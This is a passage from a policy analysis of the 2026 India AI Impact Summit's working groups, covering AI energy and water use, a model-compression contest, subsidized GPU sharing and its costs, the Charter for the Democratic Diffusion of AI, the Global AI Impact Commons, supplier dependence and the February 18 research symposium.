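The debate on pacing makes that gap more serious. Any agreement to slow down would depend on tests that show whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and a country that can't run them would have to trust somebody else's results. IndiaAI's warning about a two-tiered world would then apply to the most powerful models. The Trusted AI Commons could only partly help, because some of these tests would be unsafe to publish in an open repository. A detailed set of questions about making a biological weapon, for example, could help someone make one.

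Testers of the most capable models also need secure premises, a lot of computing power and early access from the developer. Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland use the next summit to discuss an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models independently for countries that can't afford to do it themselves. India could support that plan and still build up its own institute, which would need skilled testers to use the audit results.

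## Energy use and science: two working groups under "planet"

Developers need electricity as well as chips, and many countries have too little of it. The resilience, innovation and efficiency group linked this shortage to AI's environmental impact. IndiaAI warned that data centers would use nearly 3% of the world's electricity by 2030 and put more pressure on water supplies in dry regions. It argued that these demands make resource-heavy AI "unviable for many parts of the Global South". A system that needs less energy would therefore pollute less and be practical for more countries.

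### The case for smaller models

France promoted this idea before India did. In June 2024 it published a voluntary standard for "frugal AI", according to the French Ministry of Environment (2025). At the Paris summit, Modi said clean energy wasn't enough and that "AI models must also be efficient and sustainable", as Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reported. India's AI governance guidelines, published by the Press Information Bureau, encourage smaller, "lightweight" models.

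Engineers can shrink a model by storing its numbers with less precision (quantization), removing the parts that contribute little (pruning), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). A clinic with frequent power cuts might then run a speech model on one computer with a battery, whereas a large model would need a data center and a steady internet connection.

The argument is stronger for hosting AI than for using it. A student in a country with a weak grid can use a chatbot that runs on servers abroad if she has a charged phone and a signal. But developers in her country will struggle to host their own service, and people without a signal can't use the chatbot at all. Small models help with both problems, but they usually can't match the largest models on hard tasks. If a country relied on them alone, more of its people could use AI, but that AI would be less capable.

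### The guiding principles

The group produced ten Voluntary Guiding Principles on Resilient, Innovative and Efficient AI. *International Green AI initiatives*, the Coalition for Sustainable AI's inventory of projects, describes them as a roadmap for widely accessible AI that uses few resources, and says 22 nations back them. The coalition is an informal network that President Macron launched at the Paris summit.

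In the text of the New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs, all 92 endorsers "recognize" that the principles "would guide us" toward efficient systems. This wording is more supportive than "take note of", which they used for the group's playbook, but neither phrase creates a duty.

Governments could act on the principles through their own purchasing. The Coalition for Sustainable AI quotes a passage that encourages countries to use public procurement to spread resilient infrastructure, energy-efficient hardware and "resource-conscious AI models and services". A ministry buying translation software, for example, could give every bidder the same thousand pages and the same hardware, reject any system below a set accuracy, then measure the electricity the others used and include it when comparing prices. Sellers would have to produce figures that few customers now ask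 for, and the ministry wouldn't need a new law. The coalition planned to launch a guide to this kind of purchasing in the second half of 2026.

### The playbook on resilient infrastructure

The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers the larger systems that AI depends on. In the foreword, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan names only France as co-chair, which is further evidence that the United Arab Emirates didn't help lead the group. The consultancy Dalberg says in *Can AI and climate resilience advance hand in hand* that it wrote the playbook.

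The playbook identifies two main obstacles. Clean and reliable power is in short supply, and companies build data centers near users and good network connections, even where water is already scarce. A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people.

Construction times make the power shortage worse. A data center or a solar plant takes about two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten. Solar and wind power also vary with the weather, while a data center needs electricity day and night. The playbook, which India's power secretary introduced, therefore expects fossil fuels to meet much of the extra demand in the near term.

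The playbook sorts countries into four types and suggests a different path for each. The measures in the last column illustrate what a government on that path would need to know.

| Type of country | Suggested path | What a government could measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Energy Accelerators | Use demand from AI to speed up investment in clean, steady power and the grid | Clean power added for each megawatt of new data center demand |
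| AI Scalers | Expand domestic AI within the limits of existing infrastructure | Useful work done per unit of electricity |
| Clean Power Players | Host data centers on low-carbon power and sell computing to other countries | Spare low-carbon power at each site, hour by hour |
| AI Foundation Builders | Use small, suitable models now and build up power and digital infrastructure over time | Energy and cost per public service delivered |

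These types are useful for planning, but a government can choose whichever one suits it. India talks about doing more with less, which sounds like the second type, but its construction plans fit only the first.

### The document on AI and climate

IndiaAI's list of outcomes includes a document called *AI and Climate*. It is probably the work of the summit's expert group on the subject, one of several through which researchers, companies and civil society could advise the organizers. *Expert Engagement Group on AI and Climate Recommendations Report* (Ghosh, Chugh and colleagues, 2026) presents that group's advice and was published on February 25, five days after the summit closed. Dalberg helped write this report too, so its agreement with the playbook isn't independent confirmation. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the word "climate".

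The report has four principles: keep AI within ecological limits, direct it toward public priorities, disclose its footprint, and involve the communities it affects. It is much more specific than the declaration about what to measure. Its main recommendation is that developers reduce the energy used per inference (each run of a trained model), because inference accounts for an estimated 80–90% of a model's lifetime carbon impact. The report cites UNESCO research in which small, specialized models cut energy use by up to 90%, though the saving depends on the task being narrow.

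The report measures water use with a ratio called water usage effectiveness, the litres a data center consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The experts suggest a tax credit for projects that achieve 0.4 or less and also replace at least 110% of the water they withdraw. If a center's computers drew a constant 100 megawatts (MW), they would use 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, and at a ratio of 0.4 the center would consume about 350 million litres of water.

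The ratio doesn't reflect how scarce the water is, which matters because 43% of the world's data centers are in areas of high water stress. Ghosh and colleagues therefore want governments to assess water and climate risks before companies choose a site. They also recommend improving cooling systems, which use 30–40% of a data center's electricity. They estimate that automatic controls could cut this use by 40%, saving 12–16% of the center's total.

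Their estimate of three to four years for small reactors looks optimistic, since the playbook allows six for nuclear plants. Their proposal for battery storage is easier to act on. Batteries can supply a sudden jump in a data center's demand without straining the grid.

### India's data centers and total energy use

In the February 8 backgrounder from the Press Information Bureau, under the heading "Measurable Outcomes in Efficient AI Development", the Indian government projected that the country's data center capacity would grow from about 960 MW to 9.2 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. That would be about 9.6 times the starting capacity.

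The world's data centers are growing more slowly. They used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The projection is roughly double the 2025 figure and slightly higher than the playbook's 945 terawatt-hours.

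If India's 9.2 GW of data center capacity ran at full power all year, it would use about 81 terawatt-hours, or 8% of the IEA's world total. Actual consumption would be lower, because data centers rarely run at full power.

The bureau also listed three foreign investments under the group's name: 1.5 trillion rupees from Microsoft, 2.9 trillion from Amazon, and 1.25 trillion from Google for a 1 GW center in Visakhapatnam. Google's center alone would exceed India's starting capacity. The only other "outcome" was India's rank as the second-largest contributor to public generative AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. All of these figures measure growth rather than efficiency.

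Efficiency could still be improving while total energy use rises, because total use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If engineers cut the energy per task by 90% but people run 20 times as many tasks, total use doubles. If the energy per task halved by 2030, India's data centers, with 9.6 times the capacity, could handle about 19 times as many tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues think a rebound effect is likely, in which greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people use it more. Efficiency would still be valuable, because the extra use may include better medical advice or flood warnings. But a government that wants to limit emissions also has to track total electricity use and where the power comes from.

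The organizers see growth as a way to pay for cleaner power. Pankaj Agarwal, the power secretary and the group's chair, wrote in the playbook that AI infrastructure could become "an asset to energy systems, not a liability". For example, a company could sign a long-term contract for power from a new solar plant and batteries, which would help the builder raise money. It could also schedule non-urgent work for sunny hours. This would work only if the clean power arrived on time, and the playbook says clean energy isn't keeping pace with data centers.

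The critics wanted obligations, but governments didn't take up the international climate agreement hoped for in the post on the OECD site. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah (2026).

A country that wants to depend less on foreign computing has to build some at home, so India's expansion isn't hypocritical. But the organizers made efficiency the group's subject and then reported ordinary growth as its result. They could have published a target for clean power or a limit on water use for the new 9.2 GW.

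### The compression contest and common measurements

The group's clearest practical result was a competition. France, India, UNESCO and the coalition launched it on February 20, the summit's last day, according to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Resilient AI Challenge*. Teams had to shrink one of three existing models: a speech model from the French company Mistral AI, an image model from Google, or a text model from India's Sarvam.

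The judges tested every entry on identical hardware. They set a minimum accuracy, and each category was won by the team whose model used the least energy while scoring above it. This is a good design because a contest on energy alone would reward tiny models that give bad answers, and large models would have the advantage if only accuracy counted.

The organizers announced the winners in Geneva on July 8, 2026. An Indian military engineering college won for speech, a Chinese team for images and the French consultancy Wavestone for text. Wavestone (2026) reported a "45% resource optimization" with no loss of performance. If that means 45% less energy per task, running about 82% more tasks would cancel out the saving. The result shows that large savings are possible even on an already released model, but not how many services have adopted the smaller version.

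Companies measure their energy use in different ways. Jhaveri and Palat (2025), in *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts*, criticize companies for relying on power usage effectiveness, which is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A center with excellent cooling scores well on this measure even if its computers run an oversized model for a simple job. Jhaveri and Palat also say that companies buy renewable energy credits that obscure their emissions.

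Several international bodies are working on common measurements. The ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, issued an updated plan for the summit to coordinate standards on AI's environmental impact. In May the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) surveyed existing ways to measure and report the energy and resources that AI models need. G7 governments had requested it in November 2025, before the New Delhi summit, so it did not originate with the Indian group. All of this work is voluntary, so companies can still keep poor figures private.

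### Unequal access to AI for science

The expert group on climate also wanted governments to treat climate datasets as digital public infrastructure, so that researchers everywhere could use them. The science group, which IndiaAI set up to make AI-assisted research more open, had similar concerns. The barriers IndiaAI named were unequal access to compute, fragmented data systems and uneven research capacity. It feared that a few centers would make the discoveries "while others remain dependent users". It also said that many results are hard to reproduce, which slows their practical use.

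These barriers reinforce one another. A university team that wants to forecast floods needs years of rainfall and river records, which separate agencies may keep in incompatible formats. It also needs computing time to train a model and colleagues who understand both rivers and machine learning. If any of these is missing, the project can fail. Downloading a foreign model solves only part of the problem, because the team can't check its forecasts without local records.

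The Press Information Bureau's backgrounder shows what a country can do with these resources. India's weather service combines AI with conventional models to predict rain, lightning, fog and fires. A planning tool called STELLAR helps electricity distributors decide how much generation, transmission and storage they need. National spending on research more than doubled from 602 billion rupees in 2010–11 to 1.27 trillion in 2020–21, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. But a laboratory in another country gains little from this work unless India shares the tools or data.

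### The International Network of AI for Science Institutions

In response, the group's co-chairs, India, Canada and Singapore, proposed a network of research institutions. In the declaration, governments took note of the network as a voluntary platform to "pool AI research capabilities across regions among participating institutions", so its members would be institutions rather than governments.

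Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, gives the fullest description of the network. The virtual network connects researchers in universities and industry through a digital platform. It has six aims: to build a community, share good practice, strengthen research systems, pool resources and publish openly, widen participation, and help researchers find partners and funding. MDDI calls it a "connective layer" that should add to existing scientific cooperation.

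Pooling could mean sharing datasets, programs or computing time. An institution can share a dataset or a program with a thousand laboratories at almost no extra cost, but its own scientists lose any supercomputer hours that visitors use. To share computing time, the network would need rules on who can apply, who pays for the electricity and who may see the visitors' data. MDDI describes no such rules and names no members or budget. Its phrase "funding linkages" suggests introductions to funders rather than a fund that the network controls.

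IndiaAI lists the network among the summit's outcomes, but by December 2026 there was little public sign that it had started work. The compression contest, a much smaller project, had published rules, judges and winners by July, and its prizes included computing time on an Indian government platform. The network could still help a laboratory that has equipment and mainly lacks partners, but no institution had publicly promised to use it to give computer access to laboratories that have none.

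## Access to AI resources and economic use: two working groups under "progress"

The shortage of compute that holds back scientists was also a central subject for the democratizing AI resources group. The economic growth group dealt with useful AI services that work in trials but fail to spread.

### AI resources as public goods

The Government of India's issue note for the resources group starts from the summit's basic complaint that a few places hold most of the world's compute, good datasets, advanced models and skilled people.

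The note gives no figures, but other sources do. In an article reported by The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb of IndiaAI wrote that high-income countries host 86% of the world's top high-performance computing systems. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of data center capacity. According to Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026), Sangbu Kim of the World Bank estimated that over 80% of the world's datasets come from high-income countries and under 2% from sub-Saharan Africa.

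Some of the figures quoted at the summit were wrong. Digital Watch's summary of another session, *Multistakeholder Partnerships for Thriving AI Ecosystems*, puts the Global South's share of the world's data center capacity at about 0.1%. India alone has around 3%, according to Singh and colleagues, so the lower figure can only apply to the poorest countries.

The secretariat also argued that sharing would help the countries that already lead. More developers would mean more new ideas and larger markets, the world would rely less on a few suppliers, and models trained on broader data would be less biased. The secretariat added that spreading out data centers would reduce "carbon concentration". This point is weaker, because moving a data center cuts emissions only if the new site has cleaner power.

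This led the secretariat to its most ambitious idea, that AI resources could develop into "shared global Public Goods", much as countries had built open digital public infrastructure. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Open datasets and models come close, but chips and skilled engineers don't, because their time is limited. India's payments system can add a user at very little cost, but every AI query takes some computing time. Saurabh Garg, the group's Indian chair, accepted that the four resources need different methods of sharing, according to Digital Watch's *Collaborative AI Network*.

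The secretariat asked the group's members three questions:

- How can international cooperation make AI resources easier to get and afford, particularly for the Global South?
- What practical ways are there to pool and share AI infrastructure?
- What can development institutions, technology providers and advanced economies do to support access to infrastructure and foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for particular tasks?

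Only the last question concerned who should contribute, and it was the one that most needed a firm answer.

### The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI

The group's main result was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. In the declaration text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments take note of the Charter and describe it in one sentence as a voluntary and non-binding framework with three aims and a condition. The table lists each aim and the condition, with examples of what a government could do.

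| Clause | What a government could do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access to foundational AI resources | Subsidize computing time or publish datasets | How much access, at what price, and who pays |
| Support locally relevant innovation | Fund a crop disease model trained on local photographs | Who owns the model and earns from it |
| Strengthen resilient AI ecosystems | Train engineers and buy from several suppliers | How much reliance on one supplier is too much |
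| Respect national laws | Keep its own rules on data and trade | What happens when one country's law blocks another's access |

The condition matters because a government could endorse the Charter and still keep export controls in place, such as the US restrictions on advanced AI chips.

The declaration doesn't distinguish between countries that have compute to share and countries that need it, so the same terms apply to Kenya and the United States. It names no fund, donor or sum of money. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit Established an AI Governance Agenda* (2026) and The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describe the Charter's aim as affordable access, but the declaration sets no price for judging what is affordable. It also doesn't mention competition between suppliers.

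Twenty-five countries and international organizations endorsed the Charter, according to Singh and colleagues. Kulkarni (2026), in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, counts 22 countries. The two counts would agree if the other three endorsers were organizations. Harvard's Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* attributes the endorsement to the declaration's signatories, but most of them only took note of the Charter.

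Commentators disagreed about the word "diffusion". Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed it, arguing that countries gain most in the long run when a general-purpose technology spreads through the economy. Harvard's Ash Center pointed out that the word could mean the number of people using AI, the number of local entrepreneurs building on it, or AI's share of the economy. A country where everybody uses one foreign chatbot would do very well on the first measure but badly on the second.

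Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, compared diffusion to trickle-down economics, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). He meant that institutions have to move resources deliberately, because building capacity in a few places won't spread it to the rest. The declaration's wording deserves that criticism, because it doesn't require anyone to move resources.

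At the same session, Garg presented a more practical plan, a platform called MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), after the Hindi word for friendship. Countries could adopt the platform, adapt it and use it to share compute, data and models, and this too would be voluntary. Garg wanted it to raise utilization, the share of time that chips are working, and to lower the cost of arranging access. Neither the declaration nor IndiaAI's list of outcomes mentions MAITRI, so it was a proposal from the group's chair without any recorded backing from other governments.

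### What India's shared compute costs

Within India, the government already shares more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and 1,050 TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) with researchers and startups through an online portal. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau gave the subsidized rate as under 100 rupees an hour, compared with more than 200 elsewhere. The government is also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications", which probably won't be open to ordinary startups.

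Suppose a university team needs 100 GPUs for 30 days to train a speech model. The cost is the number of chips, times the hours, times the hourly price:

100 × (30 × 24) = 72,000 GPU-hours

At 100 rupees an hour the team pays 7.2 million rupees (roughly $77,000), and at 200 rupees it pays 14.4 million (roughly $155,000). Singh and colleagues convert at about 93 rupees to the dollar. The table applies the same two prices to this job and to two much larger amounts of computing.

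| Use | GPU-hours | At 100 rupees | At 200 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs for 30 days | 72,000 | 7.2 million | 14.4 million |
| One estimate of Africa's yearly need | 2.5 million | 250 million | 500 million |
| India's 38,000 GPUs running all year | 333 million | 33.3 billion | 66.6 billion |

The saving is real only if both prices are for the same kind of chip, which the bureau doesn't specify. If the cheaper chip is half as fast, the job takes twice as many hours and costs the same.

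Based on the last row, the subsidy would cost about 33 billion rupees a year if every GPU were busy all year and the Indian government paid the whole difference between the two prices. The entire IndiaAI Mission has a budget of a little over 100 billion rupees, according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). The true cost is probably lower, because the chips aren't always busy and a government that buys in bulk can negotiate a discount. Even so, few governments could afford a scheme of this size.

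At the summit, India announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Singh and colleagues. The scheme had grown little by the autumn. On October 9, Communications Minister Jyotiraditya Scindia put the total at more than 38,000, with another 20,000 being added, IANS reported. Kulkarni had given the same two figures in April. If all 20,000 arrived by December, India would have about 58,000 GPUs, roughly 42,000 short of its target.

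Scindia put the cost at about a third of the global average. That is a bigger saving than half, but it is consistent with the bureau's figures of "under" 100 and "more than" 200 rupees. If the prices were 70 and 210 rupees, for example, the university team would pay about 5 million rupees instead of 15 million.

### What a poorer country could copy

Africa needs about 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5% of that, according to an estimate that the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau presented at the summit session on funding compute. Meeting the full need would take only about 285 GPUs running continuously, less than 1% of India's pool, and would cost around $5.4 million a year at 200 rupees per GPU-hour.

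One explanation is that the estimate misses a lot of demand. Researchers who have never had a GPU don't plan projects that need a thousand, and Gitau said that many people in the audience had probably never seen one. But if the estimate is roughly right, money for chips isn't the main obstacle for now. Nigeria came first in Gitau's index of demand, but she found that its power supply and institutions made investing there hard.

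The easiest part of this work to copy is counting demand for computing time. A government can ask universities, hospitals and startups what they would train, on which data and for how many hours. Gitau used her total to negotiate for 1.5 million GPU-hours with what Digital Watch calls "UNDP Italy", part of the UN's development agency. A donor can answer a specific request like that more easily than a general request for more GPUs.

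The government could then rent the hours instead of buying chips. Shaun Seow, chief executive of Philanthropy Asia Alliance, suggested that buyers pool their demand to get better prices from cloud companies, and that public-interest organizations receive subsidies. Renting also avoids what Martin Tisné, France's public interest envoy for its AI summit, called "white elephant" data centers, which stand partly idle because nobody has the data, models or skills to use them. For example, if a government's own chips cost 100 rupees an hour when they run all the time, they would cost 400 rupees per useful hour when they run only a quarter of the time, which is twice the global price the bureau quotes.

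Neighbouring countries could share a center, but only for some work. Seow warned that a delay of 50–100 milliseconds makes it impractical for India and Indonesia to share compute. The delay is a problem for a voice assistant that has to answer at once, but it hardly matters to a team that uploads its data and waits a week for a trained model. Laws that keep data inside a country are a bigger barrier because they can prevent both uses.

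India's other shared resources may be easier to copy than its chips. Its data platform, AIKosh, has more than 7,400 datasets and 273 models, and the government is setting up 570 small laboratories to train people in labelling and organizing data. A smaller country could start with a few hundred well-documented datasets on its own crops, diseases and languages, which no foreign supplier is likely to have.

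At the summit, the moderator of the session with Sangbu Kim asked panelists how they would spend $500 million on democratizing AI. None of the four answers that Digital Watch summarizes put data centers first. Garg chose skills and specialized models that need less power, while Kim chose practical uses, because a data center cannot stay in business without paying users. These answers are a reason to question the GPU targets, though a country still needs some compute to train specialized models.

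### From pilot projects to wide use

The economic growth group addressed how AI is used. IndiaAI described a "pilot-to-scale" gap, in which promising AI projects are hard to copy or keep going. It blamed unequal resources and skills, systems that don't work together, scattered knowledge and poor incentives.

A pilot can succeed because it avoids the hardest problems. For example, an AI tool might screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in ten clinics. A grant pays for it, the developer's engineers fix the faults, and the clinics volunteered because their doctors were keen. Expanding to a thousand clinics is mostly new work, even if the software stays the same. The health ministry needs a permanent budget, a connection to its patient records, training for staff who didn't volunteer, and a contract that assigns responsibility for errors.

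India has more than 6,500 startups that focus on AI, but the World Economic Forum (2026) identified three obstacles there: too few open datasets ready for AI, no good way to find the uses that would help most, and a lack of sandboxes where developers can test a system under controlled conditions before the public depends on it.

The group tried to address these problems partly by showcasing successes. One stated aim of its Lucknow meeting was to present Indian projects as examples that could grow, according to Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Convenes Hybrid Working Group Meeting on AI for Economic Growth* (2026). The Press Information Bureau claimed that AI advice to farmers raised productivity by "up to 30–50%" in parts of Andhra Pradesh and Maharashtra. That wording describes the best results in selected places. A ministry elsewhere would want the average gain, including farms where the advice didn't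 help, and a comparison with similar farms that didn't get it.

### The Global AI Impact Commons

The group's main result was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI projects that governments can learn from and copy. In an interview with Dua and Kumar, Kavita Bhatia said the proposed commons would let people reuse and adapt proven solutions. She also said IndiaAI was considering a way to recognize projects with clear benefits.

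In their essay on the Commons, Singh and colleagues explain what an entry requires. The project must already have helped a particular group, such as farmers, students or patients. The entry then follows a standard format:

1. the main results, with the measures used to assess them
2. the organizations that took part
3. the technology, money and staff that the project needed
4. how well it could be copied or adapted elsewhere

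The third item is the most useful to a government with little money. A minister who reads that a tool improved diagnosis also needs to know that it took six engineers and a reliable internet connection. A shared format also makes it easier to compare projects that used the same technology but got different results. But it can't correct weak evidence, and curators will have to verify the results that new contributors submit.

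Singh and colleagues don't say how many projects the Commons holds. Kulkarni's figure of more than 170 innovations covers the summit's six casebooks, not the Commons.

At least one project in the Commons, a transcription system for Indian courtrooms called Adalat AI, is being tried abroad, with a pilot in Africa. According to its entry, the system suits courts there because they share a common law tradition with India and its technical needs are modest. This is promising, but many projects get stuck at the pilot stage. Singh and colleagues don't claim that African courts found the system through the Commons.

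Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, said that a farming tool took nine months to set up in Maharashtra, three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at the Indian dairy cooperative Amul, according to Digital Watch's *Building Population-Scale Digital Public Infrastructure for AI* (2026). Nilekani and his partners want to create 100 "diffusion pathways", tested routes from a working system to wide use.

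If these times are comparable, the first copy took a third as long as the original. Part of the drop must come from software and experience the team could reuse. But Amul is one organization that already knows its farmers, which makes it an easier customer than a state or a country. The figures also measure how fast the tool was ready, and a tool that is ready in three weeks may not raise anyone's income. Still, they are better evidence that AI can be copied across borders than anything the Commons had produced.

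Singh and colleagues think the Commons will become an unreliable archive unless it has permanent staff and funding. They also recommend including failed projects. If a tool worked in courts with good microphones and failed in those without them, the next country to adopt it would know to buy good microphones. Singh and colleagues work at Carnegie India, which contributed to the Commons, so they have a reason to want it to succeed.

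India has since joined a related programme as one of ten pilot countries, with others from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. It plans to share its experience with compute, datasets and digital public infrastructure. On October 9, 2026, India's telecommunications department and the UN's ITU held a workshop in New Delhi called "From Strategy to Impact". Participants reached "a shared understanding" of what an AI sandbox would need, according to IANS. A sandbox would address one of the World Economic Forum's three obstacles, but agreeing on its requirements is still an early step. IANS doesn't link the pilot to the working group or the Commons.

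### Dependence on foreign chips and models

Wider access could deepen the dependence on foreign suppliers that Deshmukh and colleagues had warned about. A startup might use subsidized compute to build a health service on a model it pays a foreign company to use. After two years, its customers, staff and software all rely on that model. If the supplier doubles the price or withdraws the product, the startup has to pay more, rebuild the service or close. Each additional startup a government helps in this way increases the country's exposure to such decisions.

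Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* warns that the world's poorer majority could end up "renting Big Tech's models". The largest offers of help come from the companies that would rent out those models. Microsoft said it would spend $50 billion by 2030 to bring AI to the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone*. The money is for infrastructure, skills, languages and local innovation, which is much the same list as the working group's. The declaration attached no public money to the Charter.

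Even open resources can help the largest companies most. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means for the Future* argues that unless governments invest in open projects themselves, AI companies can take open software and data, including volunteers' work, for free. Tisné told the compute session that many basic components of open AI software depend on unpaid work. A company could train a commercial model on recordings that volunteers made in their own language, then sell the model to those volunteers.

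Supporters answer that a country can have some control over AI without owning everything. Garg said most members of his group wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it, and that they didn't need to control every layer of the technology. He thought open-source software built from interchangeable parts would let countries adapt AI without depending on one supplier. An essay published by the Observer Research Foundation also presents openness as a defence against "vendor lock-ins".

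This reply is convincing for models. Once a developer has downloaded an open model and has a licence to use it, the original company can't switch it off or raise its price. The developer can run it on rented chips in one country this year and in another the next.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that countries could build better open models together through federated learning. In each round, each participant trains a copy of the same model on data that never leaves the country, then sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a coordinator. The coordinator combines these changes into an improved model for the next round. LeCun thinks such a model could surpass commercial ones because no single company has access to all that data.

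The data would stay under local control, which removes one of the main objections to pooling. But every participant would still need enough compute to do its share of the training. A physicist from CERN in the audience said the hard part would be organizing the countries. They would have to agree on who runs the coordinating center, who pays, and whether a participant that contributes little can use the finished model. MAITRI could be a place to settle such rules if governments adopted it.

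Pooling helps much less with the supply of chips. It can lower the price and put idle processors to use, but shared chips come from the same few suppliers as private ones. On February 20, the day after the leaders' plenary, India joined Pax Silica, a coalition led by the US State Department to secure supplies of chips and other AI components. Kulkarni saw this as a way for India to help shape the rules. CircleID's *AI the Squandered Opportunity in India* called it "the shadow behind the Summit". Joining may well make India's chip supply safer, but it also ties that supply more closely to American policy.

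Singh and colleagues include an essay recommending that India become important in some part of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that position in negotiations. This is more realistic than complete self-sufficiency. India would still rely on foreign suppliers, but the dependence would be mutual. Few other countries in the working group could do the same, because most lack India's market and the $10 billion it has committed to semiconductors.

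The critics are right about hardware, but the supporters have a good case on models and data. The Tribune's *India's AI Ambition Faces Structural Limits* says the summit showed India's power to bring countries together but no leverage over access to compute. Governments that subsidize AI could at least protect the startups they help. As a condition of cheap computing time, they could require that a project be able to switch to another model or cloud company, and ask for a test of the switch before the service launches.

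## The research symposium of February 18

The Research Symposium on AI and its Impact took place at Bharat Mandapam on February 18, the day before the leaders' plenary. It gave researchers an event separate from the working groups, where governments did most of the negotiating. MeitY unveiled the summit's logo and flagship initiatives on September 18, 2025, according to NeGD, and *MeitY unveils the logo and key flagship initiatives* lists the symposium among them. The International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad), the "knowledge partner", published the rules for submissions and hosted the event's website.

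In IndiaAI's call for submissions, *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact, 2026*, the organizers promised that the one-day symposium would turn research into "actionable, real-world outcomes". Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, said it would be a "bridge between research, policy, and practice", according to IANS's *India to host global research symposium on AI and its impact*. Shortly before the event, the ministry said it expected "clear and implementable outcomes", according to IANS's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

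The symposium was also meant to complement the casebooks that the organizers planned to release a day earlier. IndiaAI prepared the energy casebook with the International Energy Agency, the health casebook with the World Health Organization, and the farming casebook with the World Bank and the state of Maharashtra, according to Lokmat Times' *5 research initiatives driving India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025). The casebooks covered systems already in use, while the symposium covered research. A health ministry might learn from a casebook which diagnostic tools other countries had adopted, and from a research paper why such a tool fails on patients unlike those in its training data.

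### The Global South Showcase

The Global South Showcase was the part of the symposium closest to the summit's purpose. Researchers working in the Global South, including India, could apply if a leading AI conference had accepted a regular paper of theirs in 2024 or 2025. They sent an abstract and a link to the final paper. Successful applicants presented a poster and a short video, according to IIIT Hyderabad's *Global South Showcase*.

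IIIT Hyderabad's *Global South Showcase (GSS)* lists 26 eligible conferences, which the organizers took mostly from CORE, an Australian-run ranking of computing conferences. The table sorts them by field.

| Field | Number | Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| General AI and machine learning | 8 | AAAI, AAMAS, COLT, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, KR, NeurIPS |
| Images, graphics and virtual reality | 7 | ACM Multimedia, CVPR, ECCV, ICCV, ISMAR, SIGGRAPH, VR |
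| Data, search and the web | 6 | ICDE, ICDM, KDD, SIGIR, SIGMOD, WWW |
| Language | 2 | ACL, EMNLP |
| Robotics, mobile computing and human–computer interaction | 3 | CHI, ICRA, MobiCom |

IndiaAI asked for submissions by October 31, 2025, promised decisions by December 15, and wanted the finished posters by January 5, 2026 (misprinted as "2025" in the call). The organizers seem to have extended the first deadline by a month, because *What's New*, from the High Commission of India in Abuja, gives it as November 30. If the decision date stayed the same, the judges had 15 days after the deadline instead of 45.

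The call asked for originality, impact, methodological rigor and innovation, and encouraged work by teams from several disciplines. It didn't name the judges or explain how they would weigh these qualities against one another.

### Whom the selection rule favored

The rule limited eligibility to papers that expert referees had already checked, so the organizers didn't need to repeat that work in a few weeks. It also let them present researchers from poorer countries as people who had succeeded in open international competition, rather than as beneficiaries of a special scheme. Government officials who would never attend a machine learning conference could meet these researchers in New Delhi.

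But the rule favored researchers who had already overcome the barriers the science working group was supposed to lower. A university team without enough chips to run the experiments referees expect is less likely to have a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, and so to qualify. The showcase could bring more attention to successful researchers, but it couldn't help anyone publish a first paper.

The rule also favored computer science over studies of what happens when people use AI. A doctor in Malawi who tested a chatbot in 20 clinics and published the results in a medical journal would have been ineligible, while an engineer in Bengaluru with a slightly more accurate way to recognize objects in photographs could have entered. That is an odd result for a symposium on "AI and its Impact". The list leaves out FAccT and AIES, two of the main conferences on AI's fairness and its effects on society. Some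 of the listed conferences do accept work on social problems, so the rule didn't exclude such research completely.

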